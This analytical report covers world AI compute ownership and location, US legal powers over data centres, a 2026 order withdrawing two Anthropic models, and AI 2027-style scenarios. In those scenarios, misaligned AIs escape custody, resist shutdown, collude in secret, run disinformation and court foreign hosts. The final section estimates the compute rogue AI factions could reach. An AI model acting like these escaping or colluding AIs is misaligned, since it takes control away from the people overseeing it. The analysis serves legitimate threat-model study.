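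The leading system in 2019 was Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. It had 27,648 Nvidia chips, cost about $200 million and served scientists in many fields. By March 2025 the leader was xAI's Colossus, which had 200,000 chips, an estimated cost of $7 billion and over 50 times Summit's performance. Governments kept building, but the performance of the leading public systems grew by a factor of 1.9 a year, while that of the leading company systems grew by a factor of 2.7, so the gap widened by about 40% a year.

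The public share is probably well below 15% now. Pilz and colleagues estimate that their data cover only 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity. They add that governments publish much more about their machines than companies do, so public systems are probably over-represented in the data.

The sizes of individual public machines suggest the same. These four entered full service around 2025:

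| System | Home | Chips | Approximate H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, United States | about 44,000 AMD MI300A | 44,000 |
| JUPITER | Jülich, Germany, with EU funding | about 24,000 Nvidia GH200 | 24,000 |
| ABCI 3.0 | a national research institute in Japan | 6,128 Nvidia H200 | 6,100 |
| Isambard-AI | University of Bristol, United Kingdom | 5,448 Nvidia GH200 | 5,400 |

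Together, these four systems have about 80,000 H100e, roughly as much as Huawei's site at Horinger and less than a third of Colossus 1. Governments have other machines and have probably opened more since. But even if public bodies outside China owned five times as much as these four systems, they would hold about 2% of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025. Epoch AI doesn't list governments separately in its ownership estimates, so most of their chips fall in the fifth of the world's stock held by smaller owners.

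Governments have announced larger systems. The US Department of Energy plans one with 100,000 Blackwell chips at Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago. It would provide about 250,000 H100e, slightly less than Colossus 1. The EU already supports a network of "AI factories", which give researchers and start-ups access to public supercomputers such as JUPITER. It also wants several "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. A contender could not use any of these planned systems until their chips were running.

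India's government mostly pays for access to GPUs that private cloud companies own. By late 2025, its national AI programme offered researchers and start-ups subsidised time on about 38,000 of them. Even if all of these were as fast as an H100, they would amount to 0.2% of the world's AI compute. The government can influence who uses the chips, but the cloud companies run them.

In the Gulf, two state-backed companies lead data centre construction, G42 in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Humain in Saudi Arabia. Europe 2031 lists announced sites of 5 GW in the UAE and 3.5 GW in Saudi Arabia, but US export approvals suggest that they will be smaller at first. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed each company to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or roughly 90,000 H100e. The companies may have installed fewer than that, and later approvals may have raised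 the limit.

Some public machines could be more useful in a crisis than their size suggests. The US government built El Capitan mainly to simulate nuclear weapons, and its classified work runs on an air-gapped network. People could use it to run their own trusted AI systems, for example to look for signs of intrusion elsewhere, though it has only 44,000 H100e, compared with the 1.74 million that OpenAI used in December 2025.

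### Where the machines are

A government's police, courts and regulators have power over data centres on its territory, whoever owns them. The United States has received 72% of the AI compute delivered since 2022 and China about 10%, according to estimates based on customs data in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

In their supercomputer study, Pilz and colleagues used a separate method, adding up the individual sites they knew of. They found that about 75% of the combined performance was in the United States and 15% in China in March 2025. The two methods nearly agree on the American share but agree less well on China, where Pilz and colleagues suspect that poor coverage may have distorted their data for earlier years.

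Neither source gives a complete breakdown for other countries. Europe 2031 puts Europe at about 5% of the world total, measured in power. Combining this with the customs data, and assuming that the shares also hold for the 16 million H100e running at the end of 2025, gives a rough division:

| Location | Share | Millions of H100e running |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 72% | 11.5 |
| China | 10% | 1.6 |
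| Europe | about 5% | 0.8 |
| Everywhere else | about 13% | 2.1 |

The last row includes most of the million or so H100e that Chinese companies rent abroad, largely in Southeast Asia. Subtracting those leaves a little over a million for the Gulf states, India, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia and every other country. One of these countries could have had much more than half the compute OpenAI used only if the others had almost none.

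The United States, by contrast, had 11.5 million H100e on its soil, more than six times OpenAI's total. If the US government could direct all of them, it could decide a contest between any two developers, and an AI that won over the right officials would have a legal way to use most of the world's compute. So it matters a lot what American law lets officials do with machines they don't own.

### What the Defense Production Act allows

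The broadest American power over private industry is the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct companies in the interest of national defence. In 2003 Congress widened the Act's definition of "national defense" to cover the protection of critical infrastructure, including computer-based systems, so data centres probably fall within the Act.

In February 2026, US Defense Secretary Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply its models on the Pentagon's terms. Anthropic had refused to let the military use them for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains how far the law would support such a demand.

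Its best-established power lets the government place an order that a company must fill before anyone else's. Agencies use this power regularly, including for software and IT services. Applied to compute, it would probably let the government buy a large block of a cloud company's GPU time and receive it ahead of OpenAI or Anthropic.

The president can also make a company accept a contract it doesn't want, and can "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions seem necessary for national defence. On a plain reading, the president could use this power to decide which customers get a data centre's machines. In some AI scenarios, a president moves compute from one developer to another this way. The government used the allocation power to ration aluminium and copper during the Korean War. It has hardly used the power since, Rozenshtein notes, so nobody can be sure how a court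 would treat an order to reallocate GPUs.

The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains that the law also sets conditions. The president must find that a material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and the government must be unable to meet its needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. The current shortage of AI chips might make that case easy to argue. A company can normally refuse an order for a service it doesn't provide, but the Commerce Department can overrule it.

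Courts could be a bigger obstacle. They have become sceptical of agencies that claim vast powers from vague wording, and in a case like Anthropic's they can sometimes suspend an order within days. Rozenshtein expects a company to obey under protest while it sues, because refusing is a crime. The government might therefore have the use of the machines for several days before a judge ruled, which could be enough in a fast-moving contest.

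The Act originally allowed the government to requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, an American budget watchdog. So a president could probably use the Act to claim time on Amazon's machines, but would need another law to take over the machines themselves.

Most of the remaining powers under the Defense Production Act were due to expire on 30 September 2026. In April a House committee voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would extend them to 2031 but limit the priority power to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. On 22 October, Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) described new money under the Act for a gas pipeline. This doesn't prove that the power to compel companies is still in force, because the government may be using funds it already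 had.

The Act has lapsed before, from October 1990 to August 1991 and again in October and November 2025. If a crisis occurred during such a lapse, the president would not have the Act's powers until Congress acted. However, the government may not need to use a power formally. Rozenshtein cites Baker, a former chief judge of the US military's appeals court, who observed that the possibility of an order can be enough to persuade a company to reach an agreement.

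Export controls let the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends certain goods or technology to a foreign buyer. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States also counts as an export. The department can impose the requirement at once, without the usual public notice, by sending a company a private "is informed" letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

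These controls can keep new chips out of a country or cut off a foreign customer, but they offer no obvious way to dictate what an American data centre runs for American customers or to give its machines to someone else.

### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict access to an AI model for the first time. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, then the company's two most advanced models. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

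Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone, as Rozenshtein recounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). Hundreds of millions of people had been able to use Fable 5. Anthropic publicly disagreed with the order but obeyed it without waiting for a court to rule.

The government and Anthropic disagreed about the danger. The government acted after a partner of both, reportedly Amazon, showed that it could bypass Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that bypassing them could make a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique had revealed only a few minor flaws, which other public models could also find.

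Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and one of its largest providers of computing capacity. If Amazon was the source, it helped bring about the withdrawal of two Anthropic models without switching off any chips. A provider that feared a lawsuit for breaking its contract might find it easier to restrain a customer by talking to the government.

The government relaxed the order in stages. *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (Chatham House, 2026) describes the first step as a partial release of Mythos 5 on 26 June. Tech Policy Press quotes the Commerce Secretary's letter, which allowed a list of "certain trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign employees to use the model. For a few days, officials chose which organisations could use one of the world's most capable AI systems.

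The department lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June after a review, according to Miller (2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Access began to return on 1 July, according to Stanciuc (2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

The legal basis was weak in places. A model's weights, the numbers that make it up, are technology that a company could export, but customers who use the model online never receive them. Export controls haven't traditionally covered remote use of American software, which is why the House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to include it. According to a blog essay for the Harvard Law Review, the government had also itself rescinded the rule that would have put model weights on the control list. Phillips-Robins, a policy researcher quoted by Gizmodo, said that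 export laws are "not a roving license to ban unsafe products".

Despite legal doubts, the US government took two leading models off the market in an evening without owning any of the chips they ran on. It has since built on that power. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, argues that the June order turned the administration's "voluntary framework" for testing new models into a licensing system in practice. The framework was still unpublished in October, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026).

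The order covered access to two models, Fable and Mythos, but not the hardware they ran on. Anthropic's other models kept running, and the company could presumably use the freed machines for other work. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that anyone told Amazon or Google to switch off a server or give it to another customer. The episode is strong evidence that officials can quickly stop a company from offering a model, but it provides almost none about whether they could seize compute or move it from one AI to another.

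The order also depended on Anthropic obeying it. A letter to the company's managers would do little against an AI that controlled those managers or had copied itself to machines elsewhere. As Anthropic described it, the order didn't cover American employees, so a misaligned model could in principle have kept working inside the company. To stop it there, someone would have had to shut down the machines.

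To move compute between rivals, officials would have to identify machines that suited the new tenant's software, order the owner to replace one tenant with the other, and defend that order in court. Data centre staff would also have to cooperate. The Defense Production Act might provide a legal basis for the order, but export controls almost certainly wouldn't.

### Plans to spread compute across more countries

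The June order most directly affected foreign users, its stated target. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) describes it as a warning to other countries not to build their future on American AI. The order gave governments that already wanted their own data centres another argument for building them.

A few days earlier, researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, had proposed in *The Compute Coalition* that a group of democracies combine their land, electricity, capital and supply chains to build up compute (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). They doubt that any democracy, even the United States, can build enough alone. They expect the countries that host AI data centres to influence who controls AI and what values it has. They also think authoritarian governments are more likely to hide failures, which would make a catastrophic accident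 more likely if those governments led.

America's allies are starting with little AI computing power. Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less than Amazon's campus for Anthropic in Indiana, which had the equivalent of about 470,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025. Australia, Italy and South Korea have no major AI site known to be operating.

The Carnegie team built a financial model of what would attract data centres and found that the most important factor was how soon a site could start running. A one-year delay would cost a 100 MW American data centre more than $500 million over its lifetime, or over 5% of its value. Doubling its electricity price would cost less than that delay. Chips and servers make up most of the expense and cost about the same everywhere, so cheap land and labour make little difference.

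The United States and the UAE came top of the model's ranking of attractive places to build data centres because large projects move fastest there, and Germany came last. With an extra year's delay, the United States would fall to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. If India sped up by a year, it would rise from fifth to second. The UAE's high rank is awkward for a coalition of democracies because the country is a monarchy.

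Europe 2031 forecasts what will happen without such a change of policy:

| Region | Share of world AI power in 2031 |
|---|---|
| United States | just under 70% |
| China | about 15% |
| Rest of the world | about 11% |
| Europe | slightly above 5% |

The European figure comes from a list of existing and announced sites of at least 10 MW. Europe would have about 2 GW at the end of 2026 and almost 21 GW by 2031, out of roughly 370 GW worldwide. Its share would peak at 8% in 2028.

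The early part of this path looks difficult. World capacity was about 30 GW at the start of 2026 and was growing about 2.2 times a year, so it would reach about 66 GW by the end of the year. Europe's 2 GW would then be about 3% of the total, down from 5%, and it would have to grow much faster than the rest of the world to reach 8% by 2028. The forecast also assumes that companies will build most of what they have announced. It gives the rest of the world 11% of 370 GW, or about 41 GW, but the gigawatt-scale projects on the list add up to only 24 GW. Smaller sites and projects not yet announced would have to supply the remainder.

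In a more ambitious version, Europe reaches 15% of world compute, or about 55 GW. Most of the extra capacity would open in 2030 and 2031, even if governments had decided on it in 2026. Chip factories are already working near their limits, so the forecasters expect these sites to take chips that would otherwise go elsewhere. The American share would fall by about nine percentage points and China's by about one and a half. Total world compute would stay the same, but more of it would be under European law.

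The forecasters hope that a large European share would deter foreign companies and governments from cutting Europe off. Whether it would depends largely on who owns the machines. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, compared the positions in the AI supply chain linked to each country's companies with those hosted on its territory. Swiss companies are linked to nine positions, but Swiss territory hosts only one. Vietnamese companies are linked to one, while Vietnam's territory hosts four. They conclude that neither a company's headquarters nor the location of its work is enough to establish government control.

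Norway could inspect an American-owned data centre on its territory, cut off its electricity or forbid the company to operate. It would have much more trouble running the machines itself, because the owner would hold the passwords and could manage the software from the United States. American export rules could also stop replacement chips from arriving. Hosting the chips wouldn't have protected Norway's access to Fable 5 in June, because the order applied to foreign nationals everywhere and Anthropic disabled the model for all users.

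A host government can therefore deny compute to an AI more easily than it can offer compute to a rival. Denial could still matter in a close contest, because the 0.8 million H100e running in Europe at the end of 2025 were about five times OpenAI's estimated lead over Google DeepMind. If enough of the leader's machines were in Europe, governments there could have changed which company was ahead. To promise that much compute to one side, they would have needed the owners' consent or publicly owned sites far larger than JUPITER.

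## Two scenarios in which compute shares set the terms between rival AIs

In two works of fiction, rival AIs compete and then reach a settlement based on their shares of compute. The first is one ending of *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit forecasting group, published in April 2025. The second, the same group's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), reuses the fictional companies from *AI 2027* but changes some assumptions.

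Neither story is evidence that compute would decide such a contest, because the writers chose how much it would matter. Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, calls the first story very effective as fiction but objects that its interactive graphs and citations make it look like science. The stories are still useful because they give specific numbers that readers can compare with real fleets and show what else must be assumed for a compute advantage to lead to a particular outcome.

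### A weaker AI accepts the smaller share

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain is the leading American AI company and DeepCent the leading Chinese one. In late 2027, OpenBrain's staff find signs that their best model, Agent-4, is misaligned. In the "race" ending, they keep using it. In the "slowdown" ending, they shut it down and return to weaker models whose reasoning people can read, so OpenBrain loses its lead over DeepCent.

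In AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, the US president protects OpenBrain's position by using the Defense Production Act to close the most advanced AI projects of five trailing American companies and sell most of their machines to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute rises from 20% to 50%. According to a footnote, the United States has about 70% in total. The American compute that OpenBrain doesn't have, about 20% of the world's total, is in small clusters, in critical use, or too hard to gather and secure.

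The 70% is close to the real American share of 72%. But OpenBrain is much larger than any real AI developer was at the end of 2025, when OpenAI used about 11% of the world's running compute. A 20% share would have roughly equaled Google's entire running fleet.

The transfer also meets less resistance than a real one probably would. In the story, the trailing companies' leaders accept nominal payments and agree not to sue in return for places in the merged project. Without their consent, a president would have to rely on the Act's little-tested power to allocate private facilities. In *AI 2027 Response*, Gatlen doubts that any administration would risk angering Google, Meta and Elon Musk by favouring one company.

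After the merger, OpenBrain has five times DeepCent's compute. By this point AIs do all the AI research in both countries, so a company short of chips can no longer catch up through the ideas of brilliant researchers. In February 2028, OpenBrain's AI makes research 200 times faster than it would be without AI, and DeepCent's makes it 150 times faster. So with five times the compute, OpenBrain does research only a third faster, but the gap between their models keeps growing. American cyberattacks also slow China's progress by 40%.

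In July 2028 DeepCent's new model, DeepCent-2, secretly contacts OpenBrain's model, Safer-4. DeepCent-2 admits that it is misaligned and doesn't care about China. It wants resources so it can keep doing research forever. Safer-4, which is loyal to its American overseers, reports the whole conversation to the White House.

The two AIs agree that Safer-4 will control most of the resources in space and DeepCent-2 the rest, because Safer-4 and the United States are more powerful. They set the shares through something like a game-theoretic calculation, but the story doesn't include the calculation or the exact shares. DeepCent-2 is willing to let Safer-4 overthrow the Chinese government in exchange for a few per cent more of the resources.

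Neither AI trusts the other to keep the bargain, so they design a third AI, Consensus-1, whose overriding purpose is to enforce it, and chips that can run only Consensus-1. Officially, the system enforces a peace treaty between the United States and China. Both countries replace their old chips at the same pace so that neither can gain by backing out halfway. They don't have to find every old chip, because once a large majority of chips run Consensus-1, a government that wanted to break the treaty would first have to defeat the AIs in its own data centres.

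The race ending has a similar bargain with a much worse result. Both the American and the Chinese AI are misaligned, and they design Consensus-1, which kills almost everyone in 2030, to serve themselves. Humans do well in the slowdown ending because Safer-4 is loyal to them. OpenBrain's extra compute makes Safer-4 the stronger negotiator, but it would have given a misaligned model the same advantage.

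### A displaced AI looks for hosts

Steven, a researcher working with the AI Futures Project, wrote the second scenario. His two main changes are that OpenBrain has two American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, only a month behind it, and that Agent-4 resists its shutdown.

In the autumn of 2027, Agent-4 escapes its developer's custody and allies with DeepCent's model, which is also misaligned and which DeepCent later renames Deep-2. Agent-4 seeks the alliance partly because it would have had very little compute on its own.

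Meanwhile, NeuroMorph merges into Elaris, and the US government has Agent-4 and Elaris's model, Elara-3, test each other's alignment. Agent-4 confuses the results, but the president still orders OpenBrain to stop running it. The president then has to decide which of the two companies to merge into the other. Further tests make Elara-3 look more trustworthy and suggest that OpenBrain's older model, Agent-3, may be misaligned too. The president therefore uses the Defense Production Act to sell most of OpenBrain's compute to Elaris.

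Elara-3 is aligned, so this turns out to be the right choice. If the president had read the evidence differently, the same machines might have gone to a misaligned model.

DeepCent also stops running Agent-4, as a precaution. Agent-4 has now lost its machines in both countries, so it asks the leaders of several dozen other governments to run it in their national data centres. It would gain compute, access to infrastructure and military technology, and officials it could influence. Countries without a leading AI of their own would gain the most by accepting. Agent-4 tells them that the United States shut it down for refusing to be a tool of American dominance.

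The United States threatens trade restrictions against any country that hosts Agent-4. It also offers 15% of its AI compute to countries that let American auditors inspect their large data centres for signs of Agent-4, and opens its own data centres to inspection in return. Countries that accept can use Elara-3 and adapt it to their needs, and the closest allies also get votes on some major decisions.

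This is a generous offer. Fifteen per cent of the 11.5 million H100e located in the United States at the end of 2025 would have been about 1.7 million, as much as OpenAI used and about four-fifths of all the compute outside the United States, China and Europe.

Many countries accept, but over a dozen refuse, including India, Brazil, Russia, Iran and Pakistan. They object that the compute would leave them dependent on the United States, which doesn't promise them access to later models. This is the closest humans come to using spare compute as a bargaining tool, and it fails with the countries most willing to host Agent-4. A government that fears American control may prefer a smaller number of its own machines to a larger number that Washington can switch off.

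These hosts could probably provide less compute than the scenario implies. Agent-4 approaches governments because they supposedly "have most of the compute and the power", but real governments own very little, so hosts would have to commandeer private machines as well. Even then, they would probably have had well under a million H100e in total at the end of 2025. Much of the compute outside the United States, China and Europe served Chinese companies or was in countries that side with Washington in the story, such as Japan. The hosts' armies and political influence would have been more useful to Agent-4 than their chips.

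The idea that countries would take in a rogue AI is older than this scenario. In *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group, Max Harms wrote that India, Russia and Saudi Arabia might happily host Agent-4 in exchange for help with their economies and international standing.

### Why the weaker AIs get three-quarters of space

By December 2027, Agent-4 and Deep-2 have gained control of many conventional weapons and are preparing biological ones, but they estimate their chance of taking over the world at only 10%. More time would let them gather more weapons, but their bargaining position would still get worse, because the United States would use its compute advantage to make Elara-3 far more capable than either of them.

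Agent-4 and Deep-2 have been inflaming tensions between countries, and now they push for a crisis. Iranian drones strike an Elaris data centre in the United Arab Emirates, and Russia and China threaten a nuclear response if American AI development continues. The United States retaliates against Iran but avoids a wider war. Agent-4 and Deep-2 then offer Elara-3 a deal. Deep-2 would get 50% of space and Agent-4 would get 25%. Elara-3 would manage the remaining 25% for the United States and its allies, and could do as it liked with Earth. Elara-3 recommends the deal, and the White House agrees.

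| | *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | 2026 scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Compute the US government moves | Five trailing companies' machines go to the leader | Most of the leader's machines go to a rival |
| AI with more compute | Safer-4, aligned | Elara-3, aligned |
| AIs with less compute | DeepCent-2 | Deep-2 and Agent-4 |
| Weaker side's share of space | A minority | 75% |

The side with less compute is weaker in both scenarios, but it gets a minority of space in one scenario and three-quarters of space in the other, so compute alone can't explain the difference.

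The resources could be divided according to each side's chance of winning a fight. Gatlen imagines a conflict with a 50% chance of destroying both AIs, a 40% chance that the stronger wins and a 10% chance that the weaker does. Instead of fighting, the two could agree to a lottery that the stronger AI wins 80% of the time and the weaker 20%, which keeps their relative odds at four to one and removes the risk that both are destroyed. Under this rule, Agent-4 and Deep-2 would get far less than 75%, since they would probably lose a war.

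StanislavKrym gives more weight to the harm each side can do. In *StanislavKrym's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, he argues that the 50% and 25% shares need a fuller explanation. He suggests that if humanity and Deep-2 could each destroy the other, each should get half, at least if Agent-4 stayed out of it.

Steven attributes this to the two sides' different attitudes toward war. Agent-4 and Deep-2 expect the United States to make them irrelevant eventually, so they have little to lose. They also care so much about controlling whole galaxies that even a small chance of winning seems worth the danger. Elara-3 wants to avoid mass death and, like the people it represents, would rather have a smaller share of space than risk losing everything.

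This lets the weaker AIs demand much more than their chance of victory would justify, even though they would probably lose a war, because Elara-3 values avoiding one so highly. If Elara-3 had cared only about how much of space it controlled, it would probably have refused their demands. More compute could have helped the United States defend itself against the weaker AIs' weapons, but it wouldn't have made Elara-3 more willing to accept casualties.

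Compute affects when the weaker AIs bargain and how they divide their 75%. Deep-2 gets twice as much as Agent-4 partly because it has more compute. It also has the trust of the Chinese government, which is much more powerful than any of Agent-4's hosts.

Agent-4 and Deep-2 use persuasion to help make up for their shortage of compute. They spread anti-American stories through chatbots and tens of thousands of disguised online accounts, and Agent-4 helps criminals so that frightened governments will rely on it for policing. Both AIs can lie and break laws without asking anyone's permission. Elara-3 has the advantage of telling the truth when it says it is aligned. It also has the support of the US government, which is how it got OpenBrain's machines, so in this story its advantage in compute came from human trust.

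### Enforcing the settlement

As in *AI 2027*, a jointly designed Consensus-1 enforces the bargain, this time under cover of an arms-control treaty. Consensus-1 has to run on most of the world's AI chips, and making enough new ones will take nearly a year. Until those chips are ready, governments shut down about 90% of AI compute. They also cut the fast cables between the remaining chips so they can run existing models but not train new ones.

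The public keeps most of its AI services, because only 13% of the world's AI compute had been serving outside customers. The economy still suffers badly. Data centres gradually come back online during 2028 as inspectors install equipment that can check what each server is doing.

The treaty also depends on finding hidden machines. Intelligence agencies hope to keep undeclared compute below 5% of the total. Five percent of the 16 million H100e running at the end of 2025 would be 800,000, half the 1.6 million that could legally stay on. Hidden machines would be more useful for training than the legal ones, because nobody would have cut their cables. Epoch AI thinks smugglers took enough chips into China to make up about four-fifths of the 800,000 if their owners hid them all.

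A note in *AI 2027* estimates that a hidden cluster with 5% of a country's former compute could do research only about 5% as fast as before. Such a cluster poses little risk over a few months, but over several years the country that hides chips better would gain an advantage.

The AI Futures Project has since recommended a more cautious agreement, a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July 2026. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes the project's new scenario, "AI 2040: Plan A", in which such a deal delays superintelligence until 2040. Rodriguez and Cox state in their summary of the plan that about 99% of AI compute is in large data centres that governments could declare. If so, about 1% would be in places too small to declare, well within the 5% limit. But a government could choose to leave a large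 data centre off its list.

Harms expects both countries to cheat by doing secret research while they appear to cooperate. Gatlen objects that if one AI is much more capable, the weaker one can't tell whether their joint successor contains a hidden betrayal. It might demand a larger share to make up for that risk, perhaps more than the stronger AI would give. Gatlen's lottery has a similar problem, because nobody could make the loser accept its own deletion. Harms is less worried on this point and thinks superintelligent AIs could probably design a successor that divides resources fairly.

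The human leaders in the stories are less able to check Consensus-1 than the AIs are. In a comment on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025), Thane Ruthenis argues that people without advanced AI of their own could never make a real deal with a superintelligence, because they couldn't verify or enforce it. In the 2026 scenario, many world leaders trust Consensus-1, and it eventually betrays them.

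### The writers' doubts

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, finds the second story "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic". He thinks the United States might have kept racing and won, or a world war might have broken out. He still takes seriously the sequence of a crisis followed by a grand treaty, because it happens quite often in the project's tabletop exercises, in which groups play out the development of advanced AI. According to the project's *About Us*, those exercises begin from the situation *AI 2027* describes for April 2027, so they share many of *AI 2027*'s assumptions and aren't an independent test of the second story.

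Kokotajlo also admits that Agent-4's failure to resist its shutdown was a flaw in the original slowdown ending. That ending relies on optimistic assumptions about alignment, and the team wrote it to show a more hopeful outcome. Harms thinks the ending needs "wildly optimistic miracles".

Steven is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the team, which is partly why Elaris succeeds. He thinks the treaty could plausibly have collapsed, but he wrote it as holding, largely because that was easier to model. He tried an ending without Consensus-1 and another in which it served many countries' interests, but neither worked. He isn't sure whether the two stories end so similarly because of something real or because he couldn't think of an alternative.

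The size of the leader's advantage matters too. In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik (2025) objects that the leading AI's powers grow enormously in that scenario while everyone else's defences hardly improve. Kokotajlo replied that a rival six months behind would probably lose, but that he would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader. The 2026 scenario meets that condition, since competitors are only a month behind. But Kokotajlo also said that at least one of those companies would need an aligned AI, which he thought unlikely because making a model safe would probably set a company back by more than three months.

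## How much compute lies outside an AI faction's reach

At the end of 2025, between about 10% and 62% of the world's AI compute would have been beyond the reach of AI factions built around the leading models, depending on what counts as reach. The higher figure applies if each AI could use only the machines its developer was using. The lower figure applies if AIs could also win over the companies that own most of the machines, and Chinese AIs could use all the compute in China.

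| Compute within the factions' reach | Share of world compute | Outside share |
|---|---|---|
| What the five leading AI laboratories used | 38% | 62% |
| The same, plus the rest of Google's and Meta's fleets | about 54% | about 46% |
| Everything the five hyperscalers and xAI owned | 74% | 26% |
| The same, plus neocloud machines leased to hyperscalers and AI developers | 79–82% | 18–21% |
| The same, plus all chips in mainland China | 88–91% | 9–12% |

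The top two rows are shares of the 16 million H100e that were probably running, and the other three are shares of the 20 million sold. Comparing them assumes that all owners installed their chips at about the same rate.

### What the laboratories used

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's lab and SpaceXAI together used about 6.1 million H100e in December 2025, according to Epoch AI's median estimates. Each estimate leaves out compute that a parent company rents to others, so adding them doesn't count the same machines twice. For example, the machines that Anthropic rents from Google count only towards Anthropic.

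If chips took two quarters to install, only 12 million H100e would have been running, and the five laboratories would have used about 5.6 million of them, or 47%. That is less than the 6.1 million estimated with a shorter delay, because Epoch AI works out DeepMind's and Meta's compute from the chips their parent companies bought, and a longer delay lowers those two estimates.

If the errors in the individual estimates were independent, they would partly cancel out, and the combined total would probably be between 5.2 and 7.5 million H100e, or 33 to 47% of 16 million. These figures measure the compute available to each laboratory. Some of it sits idle at times, and an AI might be able to use that idle compute without interrupting anyone's work.

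The other 62% wasn't all neutral, because some of it was available to other AI developers. Microsoft and Amazon have their own AI laboratories, and Epoch AI doesn't know how much compute those laboratories use. Chinese developers also train leading models. ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese companies could use 14% of the world's sold stock, including machines abroad. Subtracting that 14% would reduce the outside share to about 48%.

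### What the owners hold

Google and Meta could give their laboratories more machines without asking another company. If the rest of their running fleets is included, the compute within reach rises to about 8.7 million H100e, leaving 46% outside. The true outside share would be slightly higher, because this sum double-counts the machines Anthropic rents from Google.

The next row rests on the much stronger assumption that all the compute owned by the five hyperscalers and xAI is reachable. Epoch AI estimates that the hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute and xAI nearly 3%, which would leave only about a quarter out of reach. But Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have no leading model of their own, so an AI would have to win over their managers, or a government would have to order the companies to help it.

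The 26% outside share could be off by a few percentage points. Using Epoch AI's lower figure for the hyperscalers, about two-thirds, would raise it to about 30%, and using Nvidia's revised customer categories could lower it to about 24%.

If neoclouds lease between half and three-quarters of their machines to the same large companies, 18 to 21% of the world's compute remains. Nearly half of that is in mainland China, where an American AI would have trouble getting it but a Chinese one might not. Excluding China's share, only the small holders' 1.8 to 2.4 million H100e remain.

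### One faction at a time

A single faction would have far more compute outside its reach. An AI limited to OpenAI's machines would have had 89% of the world's running compute outside its reach, and one limited to DeepMind's would have had 90%. But any of this compute that rival AIs already controlled would be of little use to humans trying to bargain. If only those two AIs had been competing, 79% of the world's compute would have been outside the reach of both. If all five laboratories' AIs had been competing, 62% would have been outside the reach of all of them.

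Help from a parent company makes a moderate difference. If DeepMind's AI could use Google's whole running fleet, the share outside its reach would fall from 90% to 79%. For Meta's AI, the share would fall from 94% to 89%. At that date SpaceXAI was already using all the Colossus sites, so its parent had few extra chips to give it.

In principle, a tenant could gain much more compute from its landlords. OpenAI has contracts with Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and CoreWeave, which together had about 6.3 million H100e running. If an AI could have used all of it, 61% of the world's compute would still have been outside its reach. OpenAI also has a contract with Google, and adding Google's fleet would lower the figure to 39%.

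But leasing some of Microsoft's machines gives OpenAI no right to the others. DeepMind's AI would need the support of one company's managers to gain 1.8 million H100e, whereas OpenAI's AI would have to win over several companies that also serve its rivals. The 39% is therefore much less likely than Google's 79%.

### Models on other companies' machines

Counting only developers' own compute also leaves out some of the machines that run their models, because cloud companies sell access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models too. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that these machines might add roughly 25% to each developer's total, or up to about 5% of the world's running compute.

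By September, Epoch AI was treating the two companies differently. Anthropic pays for the compute that cloud companies use to serve Claude, so its total of 1.19 million H100e probably already includes that compute. Anthropic paid cloud companies about $360 million of its 2025 revenue as their share of Claude sales made through them. Epoch AI infers from this that those sales were roughly $1 billion, or 20 to 25% of the revenue from running Claude. Most of Anthropic's compute went to research and training, so serving Claude through the clouds used about 10% of the total, or 120,000 H100e.

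Before 2026, OpenAI didn't pay for the machines Microsoft used to serve OpenAI's models, and OpenAI's published power figures probably exclude them. These machines might increase OpenAI's compute by as much as 25%, or about 440,000 H100e. Counting them as reachable would lower the share of compute outside the five laboratories' reach from 62% to about 59%. The lower rows of the table wouldn't change, because they already include Microsoft's whole fleet.

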